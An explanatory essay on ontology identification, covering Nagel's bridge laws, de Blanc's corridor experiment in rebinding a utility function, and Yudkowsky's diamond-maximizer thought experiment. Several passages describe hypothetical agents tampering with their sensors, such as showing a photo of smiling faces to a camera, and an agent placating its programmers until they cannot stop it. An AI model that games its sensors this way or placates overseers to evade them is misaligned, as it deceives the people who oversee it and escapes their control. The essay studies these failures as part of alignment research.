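# Recovering human concepts inside a more accurate machine ontology

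## What it would mean to recover a human concept in a better model of the world

Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an agent's model of the world corresponds to a concept that people have stated in other terms. The name comes from AI safety research, but the problem is older. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how the concepts of an older physical theory relate to those of its successor, and most of the useful tools come from their work.

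Suppose a machine must keep a room at 21 °C. Its makers think of a room as something with a temperature, and they write the goal in those terms. The machine then learns better physics, and its new model describes the room as a quantum state, with nothing labelled "temperature". It now predicts the room better than before but can no longer tell a good room from a bad one. Peter de Blanc (2011) used nearly this example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may contain no atoms, at least not as basic objects. De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when an agent's goal still uses an ontology that the agent has replaced.

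A world model is what an agent uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. An ontology is the kinds of things, properties and states in which a world model describes the world. (This is the computer scientist's use of the word. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what reality consists of, as Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.) A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. A state is always a state of some ontology, so when the agent switches to a new ontology, the function has nothing to apply to. Restating the function so that it applies to the new states is called rebinding, after the "utility rebinding problem" in *Ontology identification*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

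Somebody has to find the temperature of the room inside the new model, because writing the goal in terms of sensor readings doesn't solve the problem. A goal such as "make the thermometer show 21" would survive the change of model, since the readings stay the same. But De Blanc found this kind of solution unsatisfactory, because the builders care about the room and the reading is only a proxy for it. An agent that pursues the reading may tamper with the instrument, for example by putting the thermometer in a warm box.

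### Bridge laws

Physicists have already recovered the concept of temperature in a better model of the world, and the standard account of how they did it comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's work on reduction. A reduction derives an older or higher-level theory, exactly or approximately, from a newer or lower-level one. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel treated reduction as a logical argument whose premises include the new theory and whose conclusion is the old laws, and he set two conditions on it.

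One condition is derivability, which means that the old laws must follow from the premises. Some trivial exceptions aside, they can't follow if they contain a word, such as "temperature", that the premises lack. The other condition, connectability, therefore requires an added assumption that links the missing word to terms in the new theory. Philosophers call such an assumption a bridge law.

Nagel worked through the case of a gas. Treat the gas as N tiny elastic balls in a container of volume V. Newton's mechanics, together with a statistical assumption about where the balls are and how they move, gives the pressure p:

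p·V = (2/3)·N·K

where K is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space. The law that experimenters had found is p·V = N·k·T, where T is the temperature on the absolute scale and k is a constant. The derived equation looks promising but has no T in it. Now add the bridge law K = (3/2)·k·T, and the experimental law drops out. The thermostat's goal can go the same way. At 21 °C, K is about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that knows only about molecules could aim for that.

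Nagel saw three possibilities for a bridge law: it could follow from the meanings of the words, it could be a convention, or it could be a factual hypothesis. He ruled out the first because a person who says that the milk is at 10 °C is not talking about molecules and may never have heard of them. He thought the choice between the other two depends on how one sets out the theory. If the bridge law is the only link between molecules and the laboratory, no experiment can test it, and it works as a convention. If one can also calculate K from other measurements, such as those of viscosity, then whether temperature is proportional to K is a factual question. This matters for a machine's goals because a bridge law that is only a convention can't turn out false, and so it gives no evidence that the machine is still aiming at what its makers meant.

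Nagel also noticed that a one-way link ("whenever B, then A") is generally too weak to derive the old laws. But such a link is enough to carry over a utility function if every state of the new model maps to one state of the old, because the agent can then look up the utility of the old state. This works even if countless arrangements of molecules all map to 21 °C (philosophers call this multiple realisability). Pärnpuu, who was among the first to connect Nagel's work with ontology identification, expects the cases that a bridge law can settle to be the easiest ones.

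### What survives is a corrected version

An old theory can hardly ever be strictly deduced from a newer one. Nagel's own example of an unproblematic reduction was Galileo's law of falling bodies, under which everything near the earth's surface accelerates at one constant rate. In Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance to the earth's centre, so the two can't both be exactly true. Newton's theory does imply that the acceleration is very nearly constant over short drops. At a height of 100 metres it is about three parts in a hundred thousand weaker than at the surface. At 400 kilometres, roughly where the International Space Station flies, it is about 11 per cent weaker, and Galileo's law is no use there.

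Kenneth Schaffner's *Approaches to Reduction* (1967) proposed a more general scheme that takes this into account. In this scheme, now called the Nagel–Schaffner account, one derives a corrected version of the old theory, which must predict better than the original, show where the original went wrong and why it still worked as well as it did, and bear a "strong analogy" to it. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends a similar account as the right analysis of how theories relate. Others find "strong analogy" too vague to decide anything, a complaint that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* traces to Sahotra Sarkar.

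Paul Feyerabend objected more radically that whatever the bridge law picks out among the molecules can't be what the old word meant. Temperature in classical thermodynamics gets its meaning from a theory whose second law has no exceptions, while the corresponding law in the molecular theory is statistical. An earlier edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports part of his argument, saying that most physicists would now accept that the reduction changed the concept of temperature.

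That concession matters little in physics, because the corrected concept predicts better and physicists need no other reason to adopt it. Goals are different, because someone who asked for 21 °C meant temperature in the old sense, and the corrected concept's better predictions are no reason to think they would want it instead. The two senses agree so closely for the air in a room that nobody could care about the difference, but they may not agree so closely for other things people value.

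### What reductions are for

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that philosophers and physicists had been using one word for two relations with different purposes. Karen Crowther, in *What is the point of reduction in science?*, gives his examples. When physicists absorbed optics into the theory of electromagnetism, they got an explanation of light and needed fewer basic kinds of thing. Nickles called this "reduction₁", and it is the relation that Nagel described. When they recover Newton's mechanics from special relativity by looking at slow bodies, they already have two theories of the same motions, one of which has replaced the other. The recovery helps to justify the new theory and shows why the old one was successful and when it is still safe to use. While a new theory is under construction, the demand for such a recovery also guides the people building it. This is "reduction₂". (Physicists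 say that relativity reduces to Newton; philosophers say that Newton reduces to relativity. The philosophers' direction is the one in use here.)

A thermostat in an ontological crisis mostly needs reduction₂, which justifies continuing to use an old term and specifies where that use stops being justified. Reduction₁ is relevant when the valued thing turns out to consist of parts, as a person consists of cells. Crowther argues that the same connections between theories can often serve both purposes, which seems right for temperature.

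Crowther also describes a weaker relation that she thinks is enough for most of what scientists do with reduction. The new theory only has to reproduce the old one's successful results within an acceptable error, without a derivation. This is not enough for a machine's goal, because a machine could reproduce every thermometer reading ever taken and still leave its makers with no idea where in its workings to look for the temperature. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a standard of this sort in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry notes that, by their standard, the phlogiston theory of burning counts as reduced to the oxygen theory, even though chemists abandoned phlogiston.

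### Regular and singular limits

The usual way to carry out reduction₂ is to take a limit. Some parameter in the new theory goes to zero or to infinity, and the old theory's results come out as a limiting case, the thing that the new results approach. For relativity and Newton the parameter is the square of a body's speed divided by the speed of light. Whether the method works depends on the kind of limit, and a school equation is enough to show why:

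e·x² + x − 1 = 0

Here e stands for the small parameter that separates the new theory from the old. The quadratic formula gives two roots for every positive e.

| e | one root | other root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | −10.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | −101.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −1,001.0 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

The root in the middle column approaches 1 as e shrinks. It differs from 1 by roughly e, so setting e to zero and solving x − 1 = 0 gives a good approximation to it. In a regular limit like this one, the result at the limit closely resembles the cases near it. The root on the right goes to infinity as e shrinks, and at e = 0 it no longer exists. The limit is therefore singular for the equation as a whole, meaning that the result at the limit differs in kind from every case on the way there. The equation has two solutions however small e gets, but only one when e is exactly zero.

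This happens because setting e to zero drops the term e·x², which is harmless only while that term is small. At e = 0.01, the term is about 0.01 for the root near 1, but about 102 for the root near −101, where it is the largest term in the equation.

One can recover the lost root by changing the variable. Substituting y = e·x gives y² + y − e = 0, whose roots go smoothly to 0 and −1. The lost root is now the one that goes to −1, but the other root, which went to 1 in the original variable, now shrinks to 0. What survives a limit can therefore depend on the variables used to describe it, which is a reason not to declare a concept lost after one failed attempt at translation.

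Robert Batterman argues that reduction fails where singular limits occur. Many other philosophers reply that behaviour very close to the limiting behaviour appears before the limit, and that reduction needs only this. The dispute overlaps with one about emergence, where a whole behaves in ways that are novel compared with the behaviour of its parts. Butterfield (2010) argues in *Less is Different* that emergence is compatible with reduction.

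### Three questions for every case

With these tools, one can put the same questions to any concept that somebody hopes to recover in a better model:

1. Is there a mapping from the new model's states to the old concept?
2. How large is the error, and where does it stop being small?
3. What settles the situations that the old concept never covered?

Joshua Rosaler, in *Local Reduction in Physics*, gives the questions about mapping and error an exact form. Call the mapping B, for bridge. Start with the state x of all the molecules in the room. There are two ways to forecast the temperature ten minutes from now. Run the molecules forward for ten minutes and then apply B to read off a temperature, or apply B at once and use the ordinary law of cooling from there. The mapping is a good one if both routes arrive at nearly the same number. In symbols, with D for what each model does to a state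 over a time t,

|B(D_new(x, t)) − D_old(B(x), t)| < 2δ, for all t from 0 to τ.

Here δ is the old model's error about the real room, and τ is how long it stays that accurate. The factor 2 is there because the new model should also be off by less than δ, so the forecasts can differ by at most the sum of the two errors. The condition has to hold only for the starting states from which the old model works. All of these limits come from measurements on real rooms. If we could choose them freely, we could make almost any two models pass the test by permitting a large enough error over a short enough time.

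Rosaler also warns against expecting one mapping to work for every system. A weight on a spring and an electric charge moving through a charged ball can obey the same classical equation. Their quantum descriptions have little in common, and why the classical equation works has to be explained separately for each. An engineer who has found "temperature" in a machine's model of gases may have to search for it again in the machine's model of something else.

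Neither Rosaler's condition nor the physicists' correspondence principle, which requires a new theory to reproduce the old one's successes where the old one worked, applies to situations that the old concept never covered. In Nagel's example, someone who understands temperature only as what a mercury thermometer shows may call it meaningless to say that a substance melts at fifteen thousand degrees, because mercury thermometers vaporise near anything much hotter than 350 °C. Physicists extended the word using other effects of heat, such as changes in electrical resistance, and they worked out how to do this from the laws connecting those effects. If they had extended it badly, their predictions would have gone wrong and they would have noticed.

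Goals get no such correction. Suppose the thermostat's old model gave each room a single temperature, and its makers use the bridge law to rebind its goal to a mean kinetic energy of 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A room in which half the molecules are at 0 °C and half at 42 °C meets that target. A physicist who tried to predict such a room with one number would soon fail, and would give each part its own temperature. But no measurement of the air can show whether the divided room is better or worse for its owners than an even 15 °C. The machine must still rank the two before anyone has ever stood in such a room, because it chooses what to do by comparing the outcomes of its possible actions. It can't leave the strange cases unranked, because giving them all the same number also ranks them.

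Yudkowsky concludes that rebinding a utility function decides a question of value, even when it looks purely technical. In his example, a definition of "person" restated in terms of brain regions and mental abilities will imply either that chimpanzees count or that they don't, whether or not its author considered them. De Blanc saw a form of the same problem. He suggested giving an agent utilities for only some states of a model and having it generalise to the rest, and he listed this among the difficult philosophical problems that his method left open.

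The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a doubt about whether familiar cases can settle unfamiliar ones by themselves. Suppose a machine learned to classify every new situation correctly from a finite set of human answers to purely factual questions, and that doing so requires understanding human values. If nobody put information about values into the answers, where did it come from? One reader replied that it came from assuming that a true decision boundary exists. That assumption is easy to grant for temperature, because the laws of physics determine the boundary, but for the divided room somebody would have to ask the owners.

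## An agent learns that its corridor has five places, not four

Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with the first definition of the ontology identification problem. In the same paper, de Blanc gives a procedure for automatically rebinding a utility function and tests it on an agent in a corridor. The example is small enough to check by hand, so the reader can see where the procedure's answers come from.

### Why the goal is not about sensor readings

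Like the thermostat told to make its thermometer show 21, an agent with a goal about its sensor readings can keep that goal through any change of model, but it has a reason to tamper with its sensors. De Blanc's example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design that no computer could run exactly. Part of each input to AIXI is a reward, and AIXI chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. De Blanc grants that people and other animals also learn partly from reward.

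*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent that earns reward whenever its video input shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Making the camera harder to fool helps only if faking smiles becomes harder than producing real ones. Punishing the agent for tampering may not help either. According to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), it would give the agent a reason to placate its programmers until they could no longer stop it.

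### A map from new states to old ones

In de Blanc's method, the programmers write a utility function U for an ontology O₀ that they understand. When the agent adopts a better ontology O₁, a map φ translates each new state into old ones, and the agent looks up their utility. The new utility function is therefore U∘φ. Because φ is stochastic, it may send a new state to either of two old states with probability one half each, and the new state's value is then the average of their utilities.

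The method covers only finite-state models, which have a limited number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state determines the sensor reading, possibly with some randomness. Both models must have the same possible actions and readings.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names, φ should pair up the matching states. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. De Blanc argues that two models of the same reality should resemble it, and therefore each other.

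To find φ, the method also looks for a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though φ⁻¹ needn't exactly undo φ. The test for both maps comes from bisimulation, an idea in computer science in which each model can stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, take one step there and translate back, the result should agree with the new model's prediction for the same step. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about the sensor readings. Rosaler's comparison of two routes is similar, except that it runs in one direction and over a longer time.

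The method measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i)·ln(P(i)/Q(i))

The divergence is roughly the extra surprise for someone who expects Q when the truth is P. In the corridor every step has one certain result, so the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the translated prediction gave to that result. It is 0 when q = 1, 0.69 when q = 1/2, and 2.3 when q = 1/10. If the prediction ruled out the result, q is 0 and the divergence is infinite.

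The computer then searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Tˣ is the table of moves under action x, A is the table of sensor readings, and the subscripts say which ontology they belong to. Products read from right to left, and each D adds up the divergences for all starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which conflicts with the accompanying text; this version follows the text.)

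### The corridor

The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It first believes that the corridor has four places and then learns that there are five. De Blanc writes the two models as matrices of ones and zeros, which amount to this:

| Place | Old: left leads to | Old: right leads to | Old: agent sees | New: left leads to | New: right leads to | New: agent sees |
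|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | left end | 1 | 2 | left end |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | neither | 1 | 3 | neither |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | neither | 2 | 4 | neither |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | right end | 3 | 5 | neither |
| 5 | – | – | – | 4 | 5 | right end |

The search used hill-climbing. The program starts from random maps, makes small changes, keeps those that improve the total and stops when no small change helps. Ten runs ended at several different local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves but that need not be the best possible. This is φ from the best run:

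| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

And this is φ⁻¹:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
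| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total divergence for these maps is about 6.9, whereas maps that spread each state evenly over the other ontology's states would score about 36. Translating either end of the corridor to the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. The new third place, however, comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is less than its probability of coming back as the second place (0.360) or the fourth (0.355). De Blanc's observation that a state is nearly recovered by this round trip therefore doesn't hold for the third place.

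### The right end

The paper's agent aims to stand at the right end of its corridor. U is 1 for the old fourth place and 0 for the rest, so the new values are the bottom row of φ, which is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 to the three figures given. At that precision, the goal carries over exactly. De Blanc thought this was the most plausible answer. The only other answer he thought at all plausible was to stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

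This goal is easy to carry over, though, because in both models one sensor reading occurs only at the right end. "See the right end", a goal about readings alone, would have carried over just as well, and an agent that can only walk can't fake the reading. A goal about a place that the sensors can't distinguish from others is a harder test.

### The third place

Suppose the goal had been "stand in the third place", a case the paper doesn't discuss. The values would then come from the third row of φ. The new third place has a value of 0.496 and the fourth has a value of 1, so the agent would walk to the fourth.

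The third place from the left in the old corridor was also one step from the right end, but in the new corridor these are different places. An agent that still used the old model would have called both "third", depending on which end it had walked from. If its owner wanted it beside a power socket two steps from the left end, it should now go to the third place. If the owner wanted it to guard a door at the right end without blocking it, it should go to the fourth. The method gives the same answer in both cases, because neither the utility function nor the owner's reason for it appears in the total that the computer minimises.

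The figure of 0.496 comes from the corridor's symmetry and an infinite penalty, so it isn't a discovery about the corridor either. Let a be the share of the new third place that φ assigns to the old second place, with the rest going to the old third. A step left from the new third place leads to the new second. In the old model, only the share in the old third place can make the matching move, since the other share ends up at the left end. For a step right, only the share in the old second place can. The total therefore includes −ln(1−a) − ln(a), which is infinite if a is 0 or 1 and lowest at a half. The other terms are balanced in the same way.

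A milder penalty doesn't force the split. Suppose we add up the probabilities of a wrong prediction, and let φ⁻¹ send the old second place to the new second and the old third to the new fourth. Assigning the new third place wholly to the old second, wholly to the old third or half to each then gives the same total, 4. But the new third place would be worth 0, 1 or a half respectively, and if it were worth 1, the agent would have no preference between the third place and the fourth. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper used this divergence, which isn't symmetrical. De Blanc fixes its direction by treating each model's own predictions as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation, but he gives no reason for preferring it to other measures, though the choice affects how much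 the agent values the third place.

### What the old values leave open

Colthurst (2013) objected to the formula U∘φ itself. The formula "type-checks", meaning that its pieces fit together, but it probably isn't the utility function the robot really wants. For example, a robot thinks its world is a line of ten positions, 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along as possible, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line really has a hundred positions, ten for each old one. Under U∘φ, positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3, so the robot sees no point in moving from 30 to 39, although one more step, to 40, raises the value to 4. A smooth rule such as x/10 seems closer to what it wanted.

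A commenter replied that de Blanc's map is stochastic and needn't produce such a staircase. It doesn't produce one in the corridor. If the old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones are worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which are at least in the right order.

But averaging can't value a new state above the best old one. Suppose the agent carries a lamp that should light both ends of the corridor equally. The old four-place model has no middle place, so the second and third places tie at 1 and the ends get 0. In the new five-place model, the middle place is the best one for the lamp, but U∘φ values it at 0.999, no higher than the places on either side.

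Colthurst proposed a looser constraint, in which the new states that make up an old state need only have the right value on average. Many utility functions meet this condition, and the robot would choose among them using "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple functions. That could give the middle place the higher value it deserves, but the agent still wouldn't know whether its owner was thinking of the socket or the door. Colthurst makes much the same point about a robot that is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another. He says that how cautious it should be with the new one isn't predetermined, and that the designer is responsible for supplying good meta-preferences.

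Colthurst also thought that a map rarely has to be built, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests a map as well. Special relativity, for instance, came with a rule for combining velocities. The corridor seems to be an exception. An agent that walks from one end to the other and counts four steps instead of three learns that there is an extra place, but not which place is the extra one.

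### Where the method stops

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. For the corridor, the method needs 40 numbers, 20 for each map. A model of a building with twenty light switches, each on or off, has about a million states, and a map between two models of that size has about a trillion entries. The search can also stop at different local optima, so two runs may leave the agent with different goals.

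The assumption that the models are nearly isomorphic is harder to defend. An old model can predict well enough for everyday purposes and still have a structure quite unlike the new model's. The search will still return its best map, and the paper sets no level of divergence above which the agent should distrust the result. Later researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee a translation, and have tried simple linear translations.

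In practice, de Blanc expected programmers to specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function to all of them before turning the agent on. This only helps if the family includes the right ontology, and Pärnpuu regards developers' inability to foresee the details as part of the nature of the problem. Soares called de Blanc's paper a preliminary examination of a problem that remained open. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that looking for an algorithm at all was "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many philosophical questions were unsettled.

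De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Pärnpuu's example is a devout Christian who stops believing in God. She had helped the poor and gone to church every Sunday because of her faith. She may keep helping the poor out of common decency, and she can decide this because she can ask what the helping was for. The corridor agent has only a number for each place and no record of why its programmers chose that number.

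## A diamond-making agent learns that atoms have parts

"The third place" in the corridor turned out to mean two different things, so the problem might lie in the goal rather than the method. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposed a thought experiment whose goal seems to avoid this ambiguity. The task is to specify a program that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as is physically possible. The goal is deliberately simple, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

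The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. An earlier version of the definition said "three" instead of "four", until a reader caught the mistake. Each carbon atom in graphite is bonded to three others, so an agent using that definition would have filled the universe with graphite.

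In a simplified version, the agent runs on a computer separate from the physical world and meets no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky thought ontology identification was probably the main difficulty left in this version.

### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky started, describes two ways the agent's goal could fail to refer to diamonds. The first is an unknown substrate, where the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may have parts too. The second is an unknown representation, where the programmers may know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model.

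The second difficulty is easy to see in AIXI, the theoretical agent from the corridor discussion. AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that could predict its inputs. Its makers understand what such a program outputs, because the output has to match the bits coming from a webcam, but they have no general rule for interpreting anything else in the program. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program predicts the webcam by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and acquires a motive to predict webcam bits. To count the diamonds in our world, someone would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if it had kept a count.

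### An agent that can only believe in atoms

The obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses the programmers can read. Suppose they know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, for which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. For any future the agent considers, the utility function can count the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6.

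Arbital fills the two remaining gaps by assumption. Classical physics wrongly predicts that a hot object radiates without limit at short wavelengths, so the simulations include extra rules that reproduce whatever the programmers have observed. The agent also has a fixed rule for turning simulated light on a simulated webcam into data. It then assigns a probability to each possible atomic universe, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

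Then somebody does the experiments that revealed the nucleus and quantum physics. We want the agent to conclude that atoms have parts, but none of its hypotheses contains an atom with parts. A universe of classical atoms can, however, contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest atomic universe that fits the new data is therefore one in which an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

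The agent now believes that the laboratory and nearly everything else it sees are simulated. It tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, which contains the giant computer. Arbital says it is not obvious what the agent would do. It would have no reason to prefer a planet of diamond to a planet of mud in our world unless the choice affected the amount of diamond in the outer universe.

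### Caring only about fundamental carbon

It would not be enough to let the agent believe in quantum physics. Suppose its hypotheses include quantum universes, but its utility function still looks for type-6 objects. In a quantum universe it finds none and returns the same number, c, whatever happens. The expected utility of an action a is then

V(a) = P(atomic)·D(a) + P(quantum)·c

where D(a) is the diamond that the agent expects from the action if the universe is atomic. The last term is the same for every action, so it has no effect on the choice. As long as P(atomic) is above zero, the agent ranks its actions by D(a) alone, exactly as AIXI-atomic does.

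Suppose c is 0 and the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that the universe is quantum. A plan that turns a mountain into diamond here and changes nothing outside scores 0. A plan that does nothing here but would add a single atom's worth of diamond outside, if there is an outside, scores one millionth, so the agent prefers it. Arbital therefore calls it an exact metaphor to say that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. An agent that refuses to believe in quarks behaves the same way as one that is indifferent to everything made of them.

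Teaching the goal by example can fail in the same way. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who label training outcomes by how much diamond they contain and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first world model. When the system moves to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no atoms. If so, the system's choices depend entirely on the tiny probability it still assigns to carbon atoms being fundamental.

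Commenters on Arbital's page object that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, because writing "diamond" directly into a fixed model was never going to work. They argue that whatever process first taught an agent what the word refers to could teach it again under the new physics. Soares considered a version of this in which the system keeps its labelled examples and works out again what the labels refer to whenever it finds a better model. He thought the idea promising but far from a formal method. The objection seems right about AIXI-atomic, which nobody should build. But an agent that relearns its goal has to rely on the old examples, and those examples leave some questions about carbon open.

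### Six protons, and how many neutrons?

The sensible repair is to define a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. This is a good bridge law, in Nagel's sense, because the new model explains why the old category worked. The number of protons fixes the number of electrons in a neutral atom, and the electrons determine its chemistry. De Blanc had offered a formula for making an agent rebind its goal in this way, though only for finite models, so Arbital's claim that nobody has even a candidate formula seems too strong.

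The repaired definition of carbon also has to specify how many neutrons an atom can have. Most carbon atoms have six, but about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven. The physicists of 1900 didn't know this, so their concept of carbon didn't settle whether carbon-13 counts. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, though a narrower one could require exactly six.

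Every diamond the programmers pointed to contained some carbon-13, which is a reason to prefer the wider rule, but the narrow rule fits the examples nearly as well. In a natural diamond, about 95 per cent of the atoms are carbon-12 with four carbon-12 neighbours (0.989 to the fifth power). The narrow rule would therefore give every natural diamond about 95 per cent of its expected score and leave their ranking almost unchanged. The rules would lead to different behaviour once an agent started maximising, because under the narrow one it would sort its carbon by isotope before building anything.

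One can easily choose between these rules without noticing. Arbital suggests that an agent could find carbon in an unfamiliar model by searching for things that are made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs and are bonded to four similar things. If the Xs, Ys and Zs are electrons, protons and neutrons, the description fits only the isotope carbon-12.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the diamonds are for. Diamond made of nearly pure carbon-12 conducts heat about 50 per cent better than natural diamond, so someone who wants to cool electronics has a reason to prefer it, though a jeweller does not. The difference can also affect weight. The old atomic model gives every carbon atom the average weight, which causes negligible error for natural diamonds, but a diamond of pure carbon-13 would be about 8 per cent heavier than the model predicts.

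Carbon-14 has eight neutrons and decays into nitrogen, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Each decay inside a diamond can remove five atoms from the count, because the four atoms bonded to it each lose a carbon neighbour. Yudkowsky's utility function adds up the time each carbon atom spends bonded to four others, so it gives carbon-14 a lower value without anyone having to decide whether it is "really" carbon. If it counted only the atoms in place on one day next week, carbon-14 would be worth as much as other carbon.

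The new physics also enlarges the task, because the agent can now make carbon. In a universe of classical atoms, the supply of carbon is fixed and the agent can only collect and arrange it. If atoms have nuclei, the agent can fuse three helium nuclei into a carbon nucleus, as happens in stars. The result counts as carbon under the same bridge law that preserves the agent's goal, so the agent has a use for all the helium in the universe. Yudkowsky wanted as much diamond as physically possible and would presumably accept this, but programmers in 1900 could not have considered it.

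"Bonded" needs a bridge law of its own. Pärnpuu expects a move to quantum physics to require a wider understanding of quantum effects, beyond replacing a thing with its parts. Bonds are a good example, because the sharing of electrons fades gradually as two atoms move apart, and no particular distance marks the end of the bond. Yudkowsky left the definition to the reader and accepted any crisp one that doesn't give its highest score to something we wouldn't call diamond. A chemist can put the cut-off almost anywhere, but a maximiser will look for the arrangement that meets it with the fewest resources.

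Arbital suggests using a formal method to carry the goal over to carbon-12 at least, then having the agent identify doubtful cases, such as chimpanzees if the goal concerns persons, and ask about them. Asking is sensible, but the agent must be able to identify someone to ask. If its definition of "programmer" also mentions carbon atoms, an agent that can no longer identify carbon may be unable to identify its programmers either. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's page that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about, and the ambiguity over isotopes gives his doubt some support.

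### Models with several levels

No realistic agent would track every atom. In Arbital's example, an agent that models an aeroplane would think about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. If the goal is attached to "diamond" at an upper level of such a multi-level model, discovering the nucleus changes a connection at a lower level and may leave the goal unchanged. Similarly, jewellers kept roughly the same concept of diamond after the nucleus was discovered.

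The agent can't identify diamond from the upper level alone, because imitations can pass for diamond there. Moissanite, a gem made of silicon carbide, passes the heat-probe test that jewellers long relied on, and explaining why it isn't diamond requires the level below. So the agent needs a rule for how the levels constrain one another. Arbital reported that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with multi-level models, even given infinite computing power. As a first exercise, it tentatively suggested the half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and can be described either as doing addition or as a set of logic gates. Soares suspected that ontology identification would have to wait for a better understanding of multi-level models.

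An agent that models the world at several levels can also store the same diamond in several ways. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, and an agent with limited memory will not list them all with their bonds if it can store something like "diamond lattice, 0.2 grams" instead. Its physics and predictions stay the same, but a function that counts type-6 objects now returns zero. Arbital expects computational discoveries of this kind to come much earlier than a discovery about what diamonds are made of, so the problem should appear before any new physics does.

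### Attaching the goal to computations

AIXI-atomic's utility function takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns a number. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the general view behind this design, which it calls "reductive utility". If values don't have to be defined at the lowest level of description, a mistake about that level won't necessarily affect them.

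Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), attach value to computations. Each of their agent's hypotheses may describe the physical world in its own terms, with atoms in one and quantum fields in another. All the hypotheses share a stock of programs, and each includes a belief about how the programs' outputs relate to the physical state. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of sets of probability distributions where a single distribution would claim too much knowledge.)

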